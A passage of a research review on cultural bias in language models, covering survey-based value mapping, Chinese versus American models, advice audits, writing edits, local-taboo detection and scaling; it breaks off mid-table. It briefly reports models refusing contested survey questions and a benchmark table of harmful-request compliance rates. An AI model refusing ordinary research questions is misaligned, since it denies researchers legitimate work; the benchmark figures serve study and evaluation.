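*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) is the most detailed criticism of the map method. Nguyen and Ahmad tested whether a model's answers are stable enough to reveal any cultural position. They repeated the work of Tao and colleagues in May and July 2026 with 12 models from American, French, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, using 88 countries for comparison.

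They measured three kinds of variation for each question. The first, σ_seed, is the spread in a model's answers when it gets an identical prompt ten times and only the random choices in generating the answer differ. The second, σ_prompt, is the spread across 30 versions of the prompt. These combine ten ways of describing the respondent with three tones, which the researchers call standard, friendly and combative. The friendly prompts invite the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative ones tell it to answer directly and decisively. The third, σ_culture, is the spread between the average answers of the different models. Nguyen and Ahmad combine them like this:

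noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

The models were asked whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing (1), neither good nor bad (2), or a bad thing (3). GPT-4o's answers had a spread of 0.52 across repeats and 0.50 across prompts, while the models' averages had a spread of 0.59. The first two spreads add up to about 1.7 times the third, so the combined noise in GPT-4o's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

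The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that gave usable data (42%), and above 2 for 14 of them. The highest ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic-language model AceGPT on abortion. Abortion was the least reliable question, with a median ratio of 1.38, and the question about children's qualities was the most reliable, with a median of zero.

Adding the two kinds of noise is a strict choice. If they are independent, the usual method is to square them, add the squares and take the square root. That would reduce GPT-4o's ratio on the authority question from 1.7 to about 1.2. The study probably understates the noise for the commercial models, though, because it could not fully vary their random choices. It recorded no random variation for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

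Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.41 units on the map, about as far as GPT-4o was from the average country in the earlier study. Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tones pushed models further towards self-expression and secular values. A researcher could therefore make a model look more Western just by changing the tone.

Rewording a question can also change the results. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused the survey's wording. Their rewording made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. The ratio fell to 0.95 when they returned to the survey's wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 alternative prompts, but the changes were fairly small, with a spread of 1.23 on a ten-point scale.

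Ten of the 12 models answered enough questions for a place on the map. Their average positions with the standard tone were as follows.

| Model | Developer's country | Survival (-) to self-expression (+) | Traditional (-) to secular (+) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | United States | 6.05 | -1.72 |
| GPT-4o | United States | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Mistral-7B | France | 3.66 | -1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | China | 3.38 | -0.60 |
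| Yi-6B | China | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Phi3-Mini | United States | 3.00 | -1.16 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | China | 2.72 | 3.77 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | China | 1.81 | 3.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | United States | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma2-2B | United States | 0.88 | 2.11 |

All the models are in the self-expressive half, which is consistent with that part of the older result. They have no common lean on the other axis, where four are on the traditional side and six on the secular side. Their exact positions are not reliable either. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are from the same company and model family, yet they are about three units apart. A claim that a particular model is "closest to Finland" is therefore not very informative without a margin of error.

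The critique is narrower than it may seem because the ratio compares a model's noise with the differences between models, not with the differences between countries. If all models shared exactly the same strong Western tilt, σ_culture would be close to zero and the ratio would be very large, even though the tilt was real. A high ratio means that researchers can't reliably tell one model from another on that question, but they may still be able to tell the models as a group from Jordanians.

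A low ratio doesn't guarantee a meaningful answer either. Qwen2.5-3B was among the steadiest models, with a median ratio of zero, but its secular score is so high that it lies above the range of the published plot. Nguyen and Ahmad also distinguish between answers that are consistent and answers that measure what they should.

Most of the 12 models are also small and old. The nine downloadable models have at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable connection strengths), and their median ratio was 1.05, compared with 0.46 for the three commercial ones. But scale alone doesn't determine how noisy a model is, since GPT-4o was noisier than GPT-4o-mini.

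Other researchers have found similar problems. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) shows that results change depending on whether the model reasons before answering, and on whether researchers take its most likely answer or a random sample. Libovický also checks whether a model's answers to different questions correlate as people's do. A model can match the average human answer to every question without reproducing those correlations. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) reports that just relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral choices.

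Perhaps the most worrying evidence comes from a study by Meyer and colleagues, which *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarises. Meyer and colleagues gave 29 psychological questionnaires to 56 models. Such questionnaires often include statements with opposite meanings. People who agreed with one set of statements tended to disagree with the opposite set (correlations between -0.69 and -0.82), whereas models that agreed with one set tended to agree with the other too (between +0.61 and +0.81).

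### Do other tests show the same tilt?

Nguyen and Ahmad suggest that the Western result may reflect how researchers have given models the survey more than it reflects the training data. Their own test has ten questions, all in English, and reduces the answers to two numbers. If the Western result came mainly from that procedure, it should weaken or disappear in other languages and with other kinds of test.

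Western bias persists when models are questioned in other languages. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity*, put civic and moral questions to one model in multiple languages. Its answers varied with the language but were still closest to those of people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. The model also showed compression, making WEIRD and non-WEIRD countries look more alike than they do in surveys, though it left the differences within each group about the same. Answers on personal and bioethical questions clustered around WEIRD values, while answers on political violence became more spread out.

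Atari and colleagues tried two tests that don't ask about values. In one, the model saw three words, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", and had to choose the two most closely related. People in WEIRD societies more often pair things from the same category (hair and beard), while people elsewhere more often pair things that are used together (hair and shampoo). The model's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. In the other test, the model had to complete "I am" in ten ways for an average person. It mostly chose personal characteristics, as WEIRD respondents tend to do, and rarely family relationships or social roles. Both tests were in English and used a 2023 model, but their results don't depend on a rating scale or on the ten map questions.

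Tests that use concrete situations give less clear results. For GYROval, Didenko and colleagues wrote 224 scenarios based on the same two axes as the map. Each scenario has two reasonable options, one closer to self-expression or secular values and one closer to the opposite. Twenty American, European, Chinese and Russian models chose the self-expression or secular option 57% of the time when acting on a user's behalf and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The role a prompt gives a model therefore greatly affects how liberal it looks.

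The models' ranking was more stable than their scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role on both axes, although models in the middle sometimes moved by 9 to 14 places. But nobody has given the scenarios to people, so the scores can't show which country a model resembles. The self-expressive or secular option was also listed second in about nine out of ten scenarios where the researchers could identify it automatically, so a model that simply tended to choose the second option would look liberal.

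Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into multiple-choice questions in which each option reflects a different value, such as security, tradition or self-direction. For the ten models they tested, the values expressed in a standard questionnaire had a correlation of only 0.32 with the values behind the choices. The correlation for 47 American participants was 0.41, so people aren't very consistent either. A tilt in a model's questionnaire answers is therefore only a modest guide to what it will recommend. Audits of the advice models give users in different countries are a more direct test.

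Evidence from other languages and tasks makes it unlikely that the tilt is just a product of ten English questions. But much of the apparent precision seems to come from the survey method, which may also exaggerate the tilt.

### Models built outside the West

If a model's values come from its data and its developers, Chinese models should express values closer to those of Chinese people than American models do. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3, Kimi K2 and Ernie 4.5, and ten American models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4.

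The team gave the models two questionnaires, each 20 times in every condition. One had 36 statements on the same six moral concerns as the PNAS study. The other had 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and tax cheating are justifiable. The team compared the models' answers with those of about 500 people from each country on the first questionnaire and more than 2,300 from each on the second. They adjusted each set of answers for a general tendency to give high or low ratings, one of the biases that make questionnaires unreliable. They then calculated cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of answers follow the same pattern and 0 when they are unrelated.

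All 20 models were more similar to the Americans than to the Chinese on both questionnaires. On the World Values Survey questions, the average difference in similarity was 0.30, and only 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than the American ones. On the moral questionnaire, the difference was about 0.18 and did not clearly depend on where the model came from. Asking the World Values Survey questions in a group's own language raised the models' similarity to that group by about 0.04, and so did telling the model it had that nationality.

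On the moral questionnaire, care accounts for about a third of the difference. Both the models and the Americans rated care very highly, while the Chinese participants gave it average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the question about homosexuality had the largest effect, but leaving it out reduced the difference by only about a tenth. Models and Americans also rated casual sex as more justifiable than Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment as less justifiable. The Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did.

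The moral questionnaire is the weaker of the two tests because the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. This may mean that the Chinese answers varied more, which would make any set of answers look more American. But Haslett and colleagues found that the lean towards Americans was much larger in every model than in the Chinese average. The World Values Survey comparison does not have this problem, but its main analysis excludes five of the 20 models because they refused to answer some questions.

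Two other studies also find little connection between a model's origin and its values. Huang and colleagues tested five American and five Chinese models, and the values behind their choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair. The average choices of the American participants also correlated with the models' at 0.99, so most of the agreement may just show which options were sensible replies to a question on Reddit. The study had no Chinese participants to compare with. In GYROval, China's Qwen3-Max and Russia's YandexGPT chose the second option, usually the more liberal one, more often than OpenAI's GPT-5 did in all four roles.

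Kan, He and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in a four-page workshop paper, *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models*. They report that Western models consistently put individual values such as autonomy first, while Chinese models favour relational ones such as harmony. They attribute this difference to a "cultural imprinting" that begins in pretraining and continues when people rate the model's answers. A 2024 study, which Haslett and colleagues discuss, similarly found that GPT-3.5 and Gemini were individualist and that the Chinese models ChatGLM-2 and Ernie were collectivist.

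These findings could both be right, because Kan and colleagues compare models with each other, while Haslett and colleagues compare models with people. A Chinese model may mention harmony more often than an American one and still be much closer to Americans than to Chinese people on most questions. The small effect of a model's origin on the World Values Survey questions fits that reading. The size of the difference between Chinese and Western models probably also depends on which values a test covers. The 2025 audit *Cross-cultural value alignment frameworks for responsible AI governance* found unstable values in both groups, so small differences between them could easily be noise.

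The Arabic model AceGPT could have been a useful test of the data explanation, since its developers trained it further on Arabic text to suit Arabic speakers. But it refused to answer the question about pride in one's nationality in all 30 versions of the prompt, so Nguyen and Ahmad could not place it on the map. As an illustration, they filled in the midpoint of the scale, which put AceGPT near East Asian and Eastern European countries, with no Arab country nearby. They see this as a sign that Arabic training did not bring the model closer to Arab values. That conclusion seems too strong, because the position depends on an invented answer, the model gave only a few usable answers to several other questions, and the whole test was in English. The AceGPT result mainly shows that the method can fail for the models that would be most informative.

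Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had the same problem, since it refused the questions on homosexuality and abortion in every version. Safety training teaches models to avoid contested subjects, which are the subjects cultures differ on most. As developers make their models more cautious, this kind of survey may become less useful.

### Why would a Chinese model answer like an American?

Companies reveal so little about their training that nobody can settle this yet. Haslett and colleagues think training data is probably one cause. The web has far more English text than Chinese, so a developer in Beijing who needs trillions of words will end up with many of the same pages as one in San Francisco. This would explain why models from different countries lean the same way, and why asking in Chinese changes their answers so little. It doesn't easily explain why GPT models, all built by one company, moved back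 and forth between secular and traditional values. Tao and colleagues suspect that changes in training methods, such as the introduction of human ratings, contributed to those shifts.

Shared training methods are a second possible cause. Developers around the world train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless, goals that researchers at Anthropic proposed in 2021. Avoiding harm is close to what the moral questionnaire calls care, the concern that contributes most to making models look American. *Faithful or evasive?*, a 2026 study of how models translate Chinese political texts, cites an evaluation in which models clustered more by alignment method than by nationality. But training for harmlessness doesn't obviously lead to approval of casual sex, so it can't be the full explanation. If shared methods are responsible, a developer could change the bias in the next model without rebuilding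 the pretraining data.

Some Chinese developers may also have trained their models on the output of American ones. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this, and DeepSeek's model has sometimes identified itself as GPT-4. Such training could pass on values as well as skills. As Haslett and colleagues point out, this would still leave unexplained where the American models' values came from. Copying is also hard to detect from the outside, since a model trained on GPT-4's output and a model trained on the same web pages as GPT-4 could give the same answers.

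A deliberate choice seems less likely. Chinese rules require AI systems to reflect "socialist core values", and companies have little reason to make their models more American than regulators want. Developers may never have checked the models' answers on homosexuality and corporal punishment.

The survey format could also make models look more alike than they are. A questionnaire removes most of the context that might bring out a Chinese model's training, and a model may respond as if to a test with socially approved answers. But this explains why models answer alike better than why they answer like Americans, and the similarity to Americans persisted when Haslett and colleagues asked in Chinese. Shared web text and shared training methods together fit the results best. Separating their effects would require training models on different text with the same methods, and on the same text with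 different methods, then comparing their answers with those of people in both countries.

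## What do users outside the West get?

People usually ask a chatbot about things like a rash, a marriage or an email to a manager, and rarely give it a questionnaire about their values. People outside the West often get less accurate answers to these everyday questions, and advice that is further from local opinion. The differences vary a lot between countries and models, and some widely quoted figures are weaker than they look.

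### Accuracy by language

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, published in August, reports that language models are about 45 percentage points less accurate in 16 African languages than in English and French. The tests covered language understanding, mathematical reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge questions. The figure comes from a benchmark paper of January 2025, so it describes models that companies have mostly replaced. The proprietary models tested in the newer *HealMed* had much smaller gaps, but the task was also different, since they were answering medical questions.

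The World Bank also repeats a claim that ChatGPT recognises only 10–20% of sentences in Hausa, which 94 million people in Nigeria speak. This is hard to reconcile with GPT-4o's score of 69.1% in Hausa in *The African Language Tax*. According to a note in the World Bank report, the latest models are becoming more reliable in languages such as the 13 official languages of Mali.

Models can also work less well for speakers of a language with plenty of text if they don't write its standard form. More than 400 million people speak Arabic, but models learn mostly from formal Arabic, which differs markedly from everyday dialects. In a 2026 experiment that the World Bank describes, replacing one key word in a formal sentence with its Egyptian equivalent cut a leading model's accuracy from 94% to about 65%, and another's from 90% to about 55%. The researchers looked for substitutions that would mislead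 models, so a typical dialect word probably does less damage, though a real message from Cairo would contain many dialect words.

### Spoken questions

Speech adds another step at which a model can misunderstand its user. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a new set of spoken questions in English, Chinese and Korean. Across the nine models tested, the language made a large difference and the speaker's gender made relatively little. The order of the answer options also mattered a lot, so some of the errors come from the multiple-choice format rather than from speech. This kind of test can show whether a model chose the right answer, but not whether it gives some speakers less helpful replies.

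Many languages lack the recordings needed to train or test a speech system. The World Bank reports that most African languages have less than ten hours of clearly licensed, usable audio. The shortage matters most for people who cannot read, since they can use a chatbot only by talking to it.

### Advice on personal problems

The audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* put ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman wants to keep her career, but her husband and both families expect her to give it up. Others concern an arranged marriage, taking a job abroad while parents are ageing, and a relative who is harming other people.

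For nine countries, the models received each dilemma in three versions: in the local language, in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with that sentence. For the United States, they received each dilemma only in English, without such a sentence. This produced 840 answers.

Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, scored every answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The gap is that score minus the country's average answer to a related World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale. For the newly married woman, the survey question was about gender roles. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than local opinion.

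The average gap was +0.76. It was +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. The dilemmas about women's careers and arranged marriage had the largest gaps, at about +1.8 each. The gap was clearly negative on only one dilemma, in which an employee was sure that a manager was making a mistake. The models advised slightly more deference there than the survey would predict (-0.26).

The audit reports the largest gaps for Nigeria (+1.85) and India (+0.82). But the detailed scores in its appendix imply larger gaps for Russia, China and Brazil than for India. The table below averages those scores over all the dilemmas and versions. Rounding makes some gaps differ from the published ones by up to 0.02.

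| Country | Score of the advice | Score from the survey | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.86 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.19 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.15 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.89 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.82 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.70 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.65 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.54 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.17 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | -0.43 |

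Americans and Germans also got advice that was more individualist than their own survey answers. Either the models are more individualist than Westerners too, or the two scales don't quite match. Either way, a gap of about 0.65 isn't evidence that a country does worse than the United States. India's gap is only 0.17 larger than the American one, while Nigeria's is 1.2 larger. The models also gave Indian users by far the most collectivist advice of any group, so they did adapt to India, though not fully.

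By default, a Nigerian user gets roughly the advice an American gets. The study used English for Nigeria, so the prompt that names no country should be the same text that the models received for the United States, and the answers scored almost the same, 4.17 and 4.23. When the user mentioned being from Nigeria, the score fell to about 3.8. The score for Mexico also fell, from 4.05 for Spanish alone to 3.52 once the user named the country, perhaps because Spanish could come from any of 20 countries.

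Japan is the only country whose users got more collectivist advice than the survey predicts. The audit concludes that models rely on an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-oriented society. The country rankings support this, since Japan ranks above Germany and the United States for individualism in the survey but well below both in the models' advice.

The size of Japan's gap is less trustworthy. Japan's survey score is 5.00, the top of the scale, on four of the ten dilemmas, so the advice could only match it or score lower. A country's average could reach the true end of an answer scale only if practically everyone gave the most extreme answer. The audit reports using the true ends, but it seems more likely that it scaled countries relative to one another. Nigeria has the same problem at the bottom of the scale. Its survey score is 1.00 or 1.09 on four dilemmas, so the gap on those dilemmas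 can hardly be negative.

The scoring adds more uncertainty. The two judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, and no person checked them. If both judges share the individualist lean of the models they assessed, they could have skewed the scores in the same direction, and comparing their scores would not reveal it. The judges also knew which country each user came from and could have scored by stereotype. The nearly equal scores for the plain English versions suggest that this made little difference, at least for Nigeria.

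It's also unclear that advice should match average opinion. The people in these dilemmas have usually said what they want, and the audit counts supporting them as individualist. A woman who asks a chatbot how to respond to pressure to quit her job may already disagree with most people in her country. In another dilemma, the user has had severe anxiety for almost a year, and the family objects to the therapy a doctor recommended. Advice to see the therapist would probably widen the gap between the model's advice and local opinion, but few people would call it bad advice. The audit is better evidence that models depart from local norms than that they serve users poorly.

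### Names, dishes and places

Models also make many small cultural choices that nobody asked them to make, such as what a character eats. CAMeL, the Arabic benchmark on which models suggested alcohol after prayers, showed that these choices lean Western. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the benchmark to nine Asian languages: Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati.

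Native speakers labelled 19,530 first names, dishes, drinks, authors, places and sports clubs as Western or as belonging to the local culture. The team also collected 2,173 passages from social media and removed the item each one mentioned. In a Korean example, the writer is planning a trip to Korea and names a drink to try there, so only a Korean drink makes sense.

For each passage, the team paired every local item with every Western one and calculated the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the Western item a higher probability. Two Korean drinks and two Western ones make four pairs, so if the Western drink is more probable in one of them, the score is 25%. A perfect score on passages like the Korean one is close to zero, and a model that ignored culture would score about 50%.

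Llama 3.3, Qwen2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3 generally preferred the Western item to the local one 30% to 40% of the time. The rate was only slightly higher on passages that would suit any culture, such as a post about today's dinner, so the models made little use of the cultural clues in other passages.

The method probably exaggerates the Western lean. Western authors, places and clubs were included only if they had a written form in at least six of the nine languages, which favours famous ones. The local lists had no such condition. A model may assign Paris a higher probability than a small Korean town simply because Paris appears more often in its training data, even when it has interpreted the sentence correctly.

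Other tests in the same benchmark don't show a general preference for the West. When models had to find an item in a longer passage, they usually did better with local items. In Japanese, Qwen was 18.9 points more accurate with Japanese items than with Western ones, though in Vietnamese it was 14.3 points less accurate with Vietnamese items. With English versions of the passages, the differences were mostly between 1 and 5 points. Llama and Gemma were also more likely to classify a sentence as negative when it contained a Western item.

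Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had the least Western bias in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Naous and colleagues suspect that its training data included more text from the region, but Alibaba has not published that data. Chinese models answered value questionnaires much like American ones, so a developer's location may affect a model's knowledge of local food and names more than its values.

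### Help with writing

A model can also change how its users sound. An Indian office worker might write "Kindly do the needful", a common, polite phrase in Indian English. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) measured how often such phrases survive when a model edits a text. They compiled 108 words and constructions typical of Indian, Singaporean or Nigerian English, then ran 1,490 emails, posts and news articles through five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

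The study's main result is that models removed 10.26% of these markers. But its breakdown by type shows that models asked to make a text more professional and grammatically correct removed 1,657 of a possible 3,120 markers, or 53.1%. The lower figure seems to be an average over all the texts, including the many that had no markers to remove. The higher figure is probably closer to what a speaker of Indian English would notice.

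Expressions of politeness and social position disappeared most often (71.5%). "Respected sir", for example, became "Hello". Grammatical constructions such as "discuss about" were next (56.3%), followed by distinctive vocabulary (37.1%). Asking the model to preserve the writer's cultural voice reduced the average loss by 29%. Even then, a model might keep "kindly" but weaken the respect for a superior that the word conveys in Indian English.

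Some of these users may want the edits. They asked for a more professional text, and someone applying to a firm in London may be glad to lose "discuss about". Navneet and colleagues did not ask speakers of the three varieties how they felt about the changes. The models may also make everyone's writing more uniform, including Americans'. Because the list of markers includes none from American English, the study can't show whether Indians lose more. It also did not test the larger commercial models that most people use.

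### Noticing local taboos

Someone who asks for help planning a party may not realise that one detail will offend the guests. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice such details without being asked. In France, for example, chrysanthemums are associated with death, so they make a poor thank-you present. In Türkiye, many people consider it disrespectful to throw away bread.

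The team chose 20 such sensitivities for each of ten countries and wrote five requests around each one, in the country's main language. Five of the 20 concerned laws, such as those on blasphemy or photography, where a mistake could have serious consequences. Two native speakers per country helped select the requests. The team used GPT-5.2 to rate whether each answer pointed out the problem, and its ratings matched those of human reviewers on 87.6% of a sample from seven countries.

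On average, ten leading models detected the problem in 69.5% of the American requests. The rate was 59.8% for South Korea, 52.9% for Indonesia, 51.6% for Germany, 51.5% for Japan, 47.2% for Spain, 46.1% for France, 44.1% for the United Arab Emirates, 38.5% for Türkiye and 37.7% for India. The United States leads by 9.7 percentage points, but the other countries' rates don't divide neatly between Western and non-Western. Each country had its own requests, so some countries' requests may have been harder.

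The models often had the relevant knowledge but did not use it. They recognised 83.2% of the sensitivities when asked about them in short, direct questions, compared with 49.9% when the same ones appeared inside a larger task, and every model did worse on the larger tasks. The AI-written stories about India showed the same gap. For the non-European languages, the models recognised more sensitivities when the request was in English, so an Indian user may get better warnings in English than in Hindi.

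Models built for a particular country did worse still. The team tested 27 of them, and most detected fewer than 15% of the problems. Several detected none. Many of these models are small, so the results may reflect a general lack of ability, but they do show that fluency in the local language isn't enough to detect these problems.

The other half of the benchmark measures general caution by the share of harmful requests that a model at least partly complied with. Choi and colleagues designed these requests to be hard to refuse, so the compliance rates are probably much higher than in ordinary use.

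| Model | Complied with harmful requests | Noticed local sensitivities |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.1% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 59.2% | 42.8% |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.6% | 25.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 98.8% | 13.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92.0% | 11.5% |

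Across all ten models, those that complied with harmful requests less often also noticed more local sensitivities (a correlation of -0.74). Most of that correlation comes from Qwen, Mistral and Llama, the three models anyone can download. Among the other seven, it was only -0.27, which could easily be chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed the most sensitivities but complied far more often than either Claude model. Seven models are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a developer can't assume that training a model to refuse harmful requests will also make it culturally aware.

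### Demonstrated and inferred harms

These studies show differences in what models produce, but they did not follow users to find out what happened next. Lower accuracy is the easiest difference to call harmful, because a wrong answer about a drug dose is bad by any standard. The harm from the other differences is inferred. Nobody has shown that Nigerians who followed a chatbot's advice regretted it, or that Indian professionals lost standing because of an edited email. A Turkish user probably knows about the bread already, so a missed warning may matter more to a foreigner. Whether repeated advice of this kind changes people's own values is a separate question.

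The World Bank describes a case from real use, in which a Google Health tool screened patients in Thai clinics for an eye complication of diabetes. The tool rejected more than 20% of the nurses' images because the lighting differed from that in its training data. Nurses then checked those patients' written records and sent home the ones who seemed unlikely to have the condition, whom they might otherwise have referred to a specialist. The mismatch between training data and local conditions therefore changed people's care, although the tool was an image system, not a language model, and the mismatch was in lighting, not culture.

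In Kenya, researchers gave small-business owners an assistant based on GPT-4. Businesses that were already doing well improved, but those without the practices needed to make good use of its advice did worse. The assistant measurably harmed some users outside the West, but the World Bank attributes this to differences in business practices, and nothing in its account suggests that Western bias was responsible.

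A flawed service may also be better than none. Ask Viamo Anything lets people without internet access call a local number and ask an AI system questions aloud. In Botswana, Pakistan and Zambia, callers typically began with a single exchange on one or two topics, and after five to ten uses they averaged about five exchanges on three to five topics. The World Bank interprets this as growing trust. But people who found the answers useless would have stopped calling, so the later averages leave them out, and callers may trust answers that are wrong.

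## Have newer and larger models closed the gap?

Newer and larger models usually score higher on tests of language and culture, but they don't always improve most where they were weakest. On factual questions, the best models no longer do better when someone translates the question into English. But these models still portray societies as much more alike than they are, and their agreement with local values has not steadily improved.

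### Levels and gaps

Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about Western countries correctly and 50% of questions about other countries, and its successor scores 90% and 70%. The successor is better on both groups of questions, but the gap is still 20 points. The error rate has fallen from 30% to 10% for Western countries and from 50% to 30% for other countries. The error rate for other countries was therefore about 1.7 times the Western rate with the first model, and is three times the Western rate with its successor.

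If the successor had halved both error rates instead, it would score 85% and 75%. The gap would shrink to 10 points, but the ratio of error rates would stay at 1.7. Whether a gap has closed therefore depends on the measure. A very weak model can also have a tiny gap because it fails everywhere.

Developers mostly report average scores, which hide the gaps between groups. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Held, Hall and colleagues, 2025) proposed tracking how these gaps change as models grow, and did so with 255 models trained on controlled amounts of computing.

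### Factual questions

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) tested 23 models on multiple-choice questions in 91 languages. The questions come from school, university, professional and licensing exams in 86 countries, and about 78% of them were previously unpublished. GPT-5.5 translated every question into English so the team could ask each one in both languages.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models. The last two columns use the original languages and separate local facts that English reference works cover from facts about things like folk practices and regional dishes, which appear mainly in local sources.

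| Model | Original language | English translation | Widely documented local facts | Facts found mainly in local sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.7 | 71.2 | 86.4 | 75.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.5 | 71.3 | 86.1 | 72.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.5 | 70.2 | 83.3 | 67.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 70.1 | 66.8 | 79.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 67.3 | 64.7 | 80.0 | 57.0 |
| Gemma 3-27B | 59.9 | 60.7 | 68.5 | 46.9 |
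| Llama 3.1-8B | 34.7 | 47.0 | 38.4 | 29.5 |

The four commercial models and Google's Gemma 4 did better in the original language than in English. The other 18 did better in English, by up to 12 points. With the strongest models, then, users no longer gain by translating an exam question into English first, which removes one old disadvantage.

Poor translations probably account for some of this, since people did not check all of them. On subjects such as mathematics and physics, where local knowledge shouldn't matter, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher in the original language. On facts found mainly in local sources, its advantage was 11.9 points. Translation errors could therefore explain about half of that advantage, or more if local terms are harder to translate.

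The accuracy gap between well-documented and less documented local facts has not closed. It averages 14.5 points for the commercial models and 14.4 for the downloadable ones, although the commercial models are far more accurate overall. The downloadable models make about 1.3 times as many errors on the less documented facts as on the well-documented ones, and the commercial models make about 1.9 times as many. This comparison is a little unfair to the commercial models, because several of the small models score barely above the 25% expected from random guessing, which leaves less room for a gap.

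The gap also persisted across two generations of Gemma. From Gemma 3-27B to Gemma 4-31B, accuracy rose by 11.5 points on well-documented local facts and by 10.1 points on less well-documented ones, so the gap widened by 1.4 points.

Some facts seem to be missing from all the models. On 13.6% of the questions about local facts, the models as a group did no better than guessing in either language. The share exceeds 30% for a few countries. Among countries with many questions, it is highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

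Size has a less certain effect on the English advantage. On questions that don't depend on a place, Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that larger downloadable models have a smaller gap between English and the original language. Their published scores suggest that the gap may shrink with size, but five model families are too few to settle the question. The gap falls from 9.2 to 4.0 points between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, and from 16.3 to 10.1 between the two Llama 3.1 models. It also shrinks in the Qwen 3 and Aya Expanse families, but stays at 9.2 in Apertus, a Swiss family.

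Other tests also give mixed results on size. In *Ticket-Bench* (2025), a multilingual test of AI agents, the largest GPT-OSS models and the largest Qwen3 models with a "mixture of experts" design performed more evenly across languages than smaller ones. Qwen2.5, the standard Qwen3 models and xLAM-2 performed less evenly as size increased. An earlier study, *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others* (2024), tested two early model families using only English social media posts, so that language differences could not explain the result. Both families predicted posts from some parts of the world better than others, and size made little difference.

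### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Earlier research found that language models are better than most people at estimating how acceptable Americans find everyday behavior, such as arguing at a party or kissing in a public park. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models can also estimate how these judgments differ between societies.

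Researchers compared four models' estimates with ratings from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios. Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviours, such as arguing, eating or flirting, with one of ten situations. Ratings run from -2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). The researchers named a society and a scenario, asked the model in English to estimate the average rating, and repeated each request five times.

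The two most relevant measures here are the spread ratio and the correlation. The spread ratio divides the variation between societies in a model's estimates by the variation in the survey. A ratio of 1 means the estimates differ between societies as much as the survey results do, and the further it falls below 1, the more the estimates understate those differences. The correlation measures how well the estimates match the survey on which societies are more accepting of a given behaviour. It is 1 if the estimates follow the survey perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

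| Model | Spread ratio (95% interval) | Correlation | Correlation corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 (0.42–0.57) | 0.27 | 0.32 |
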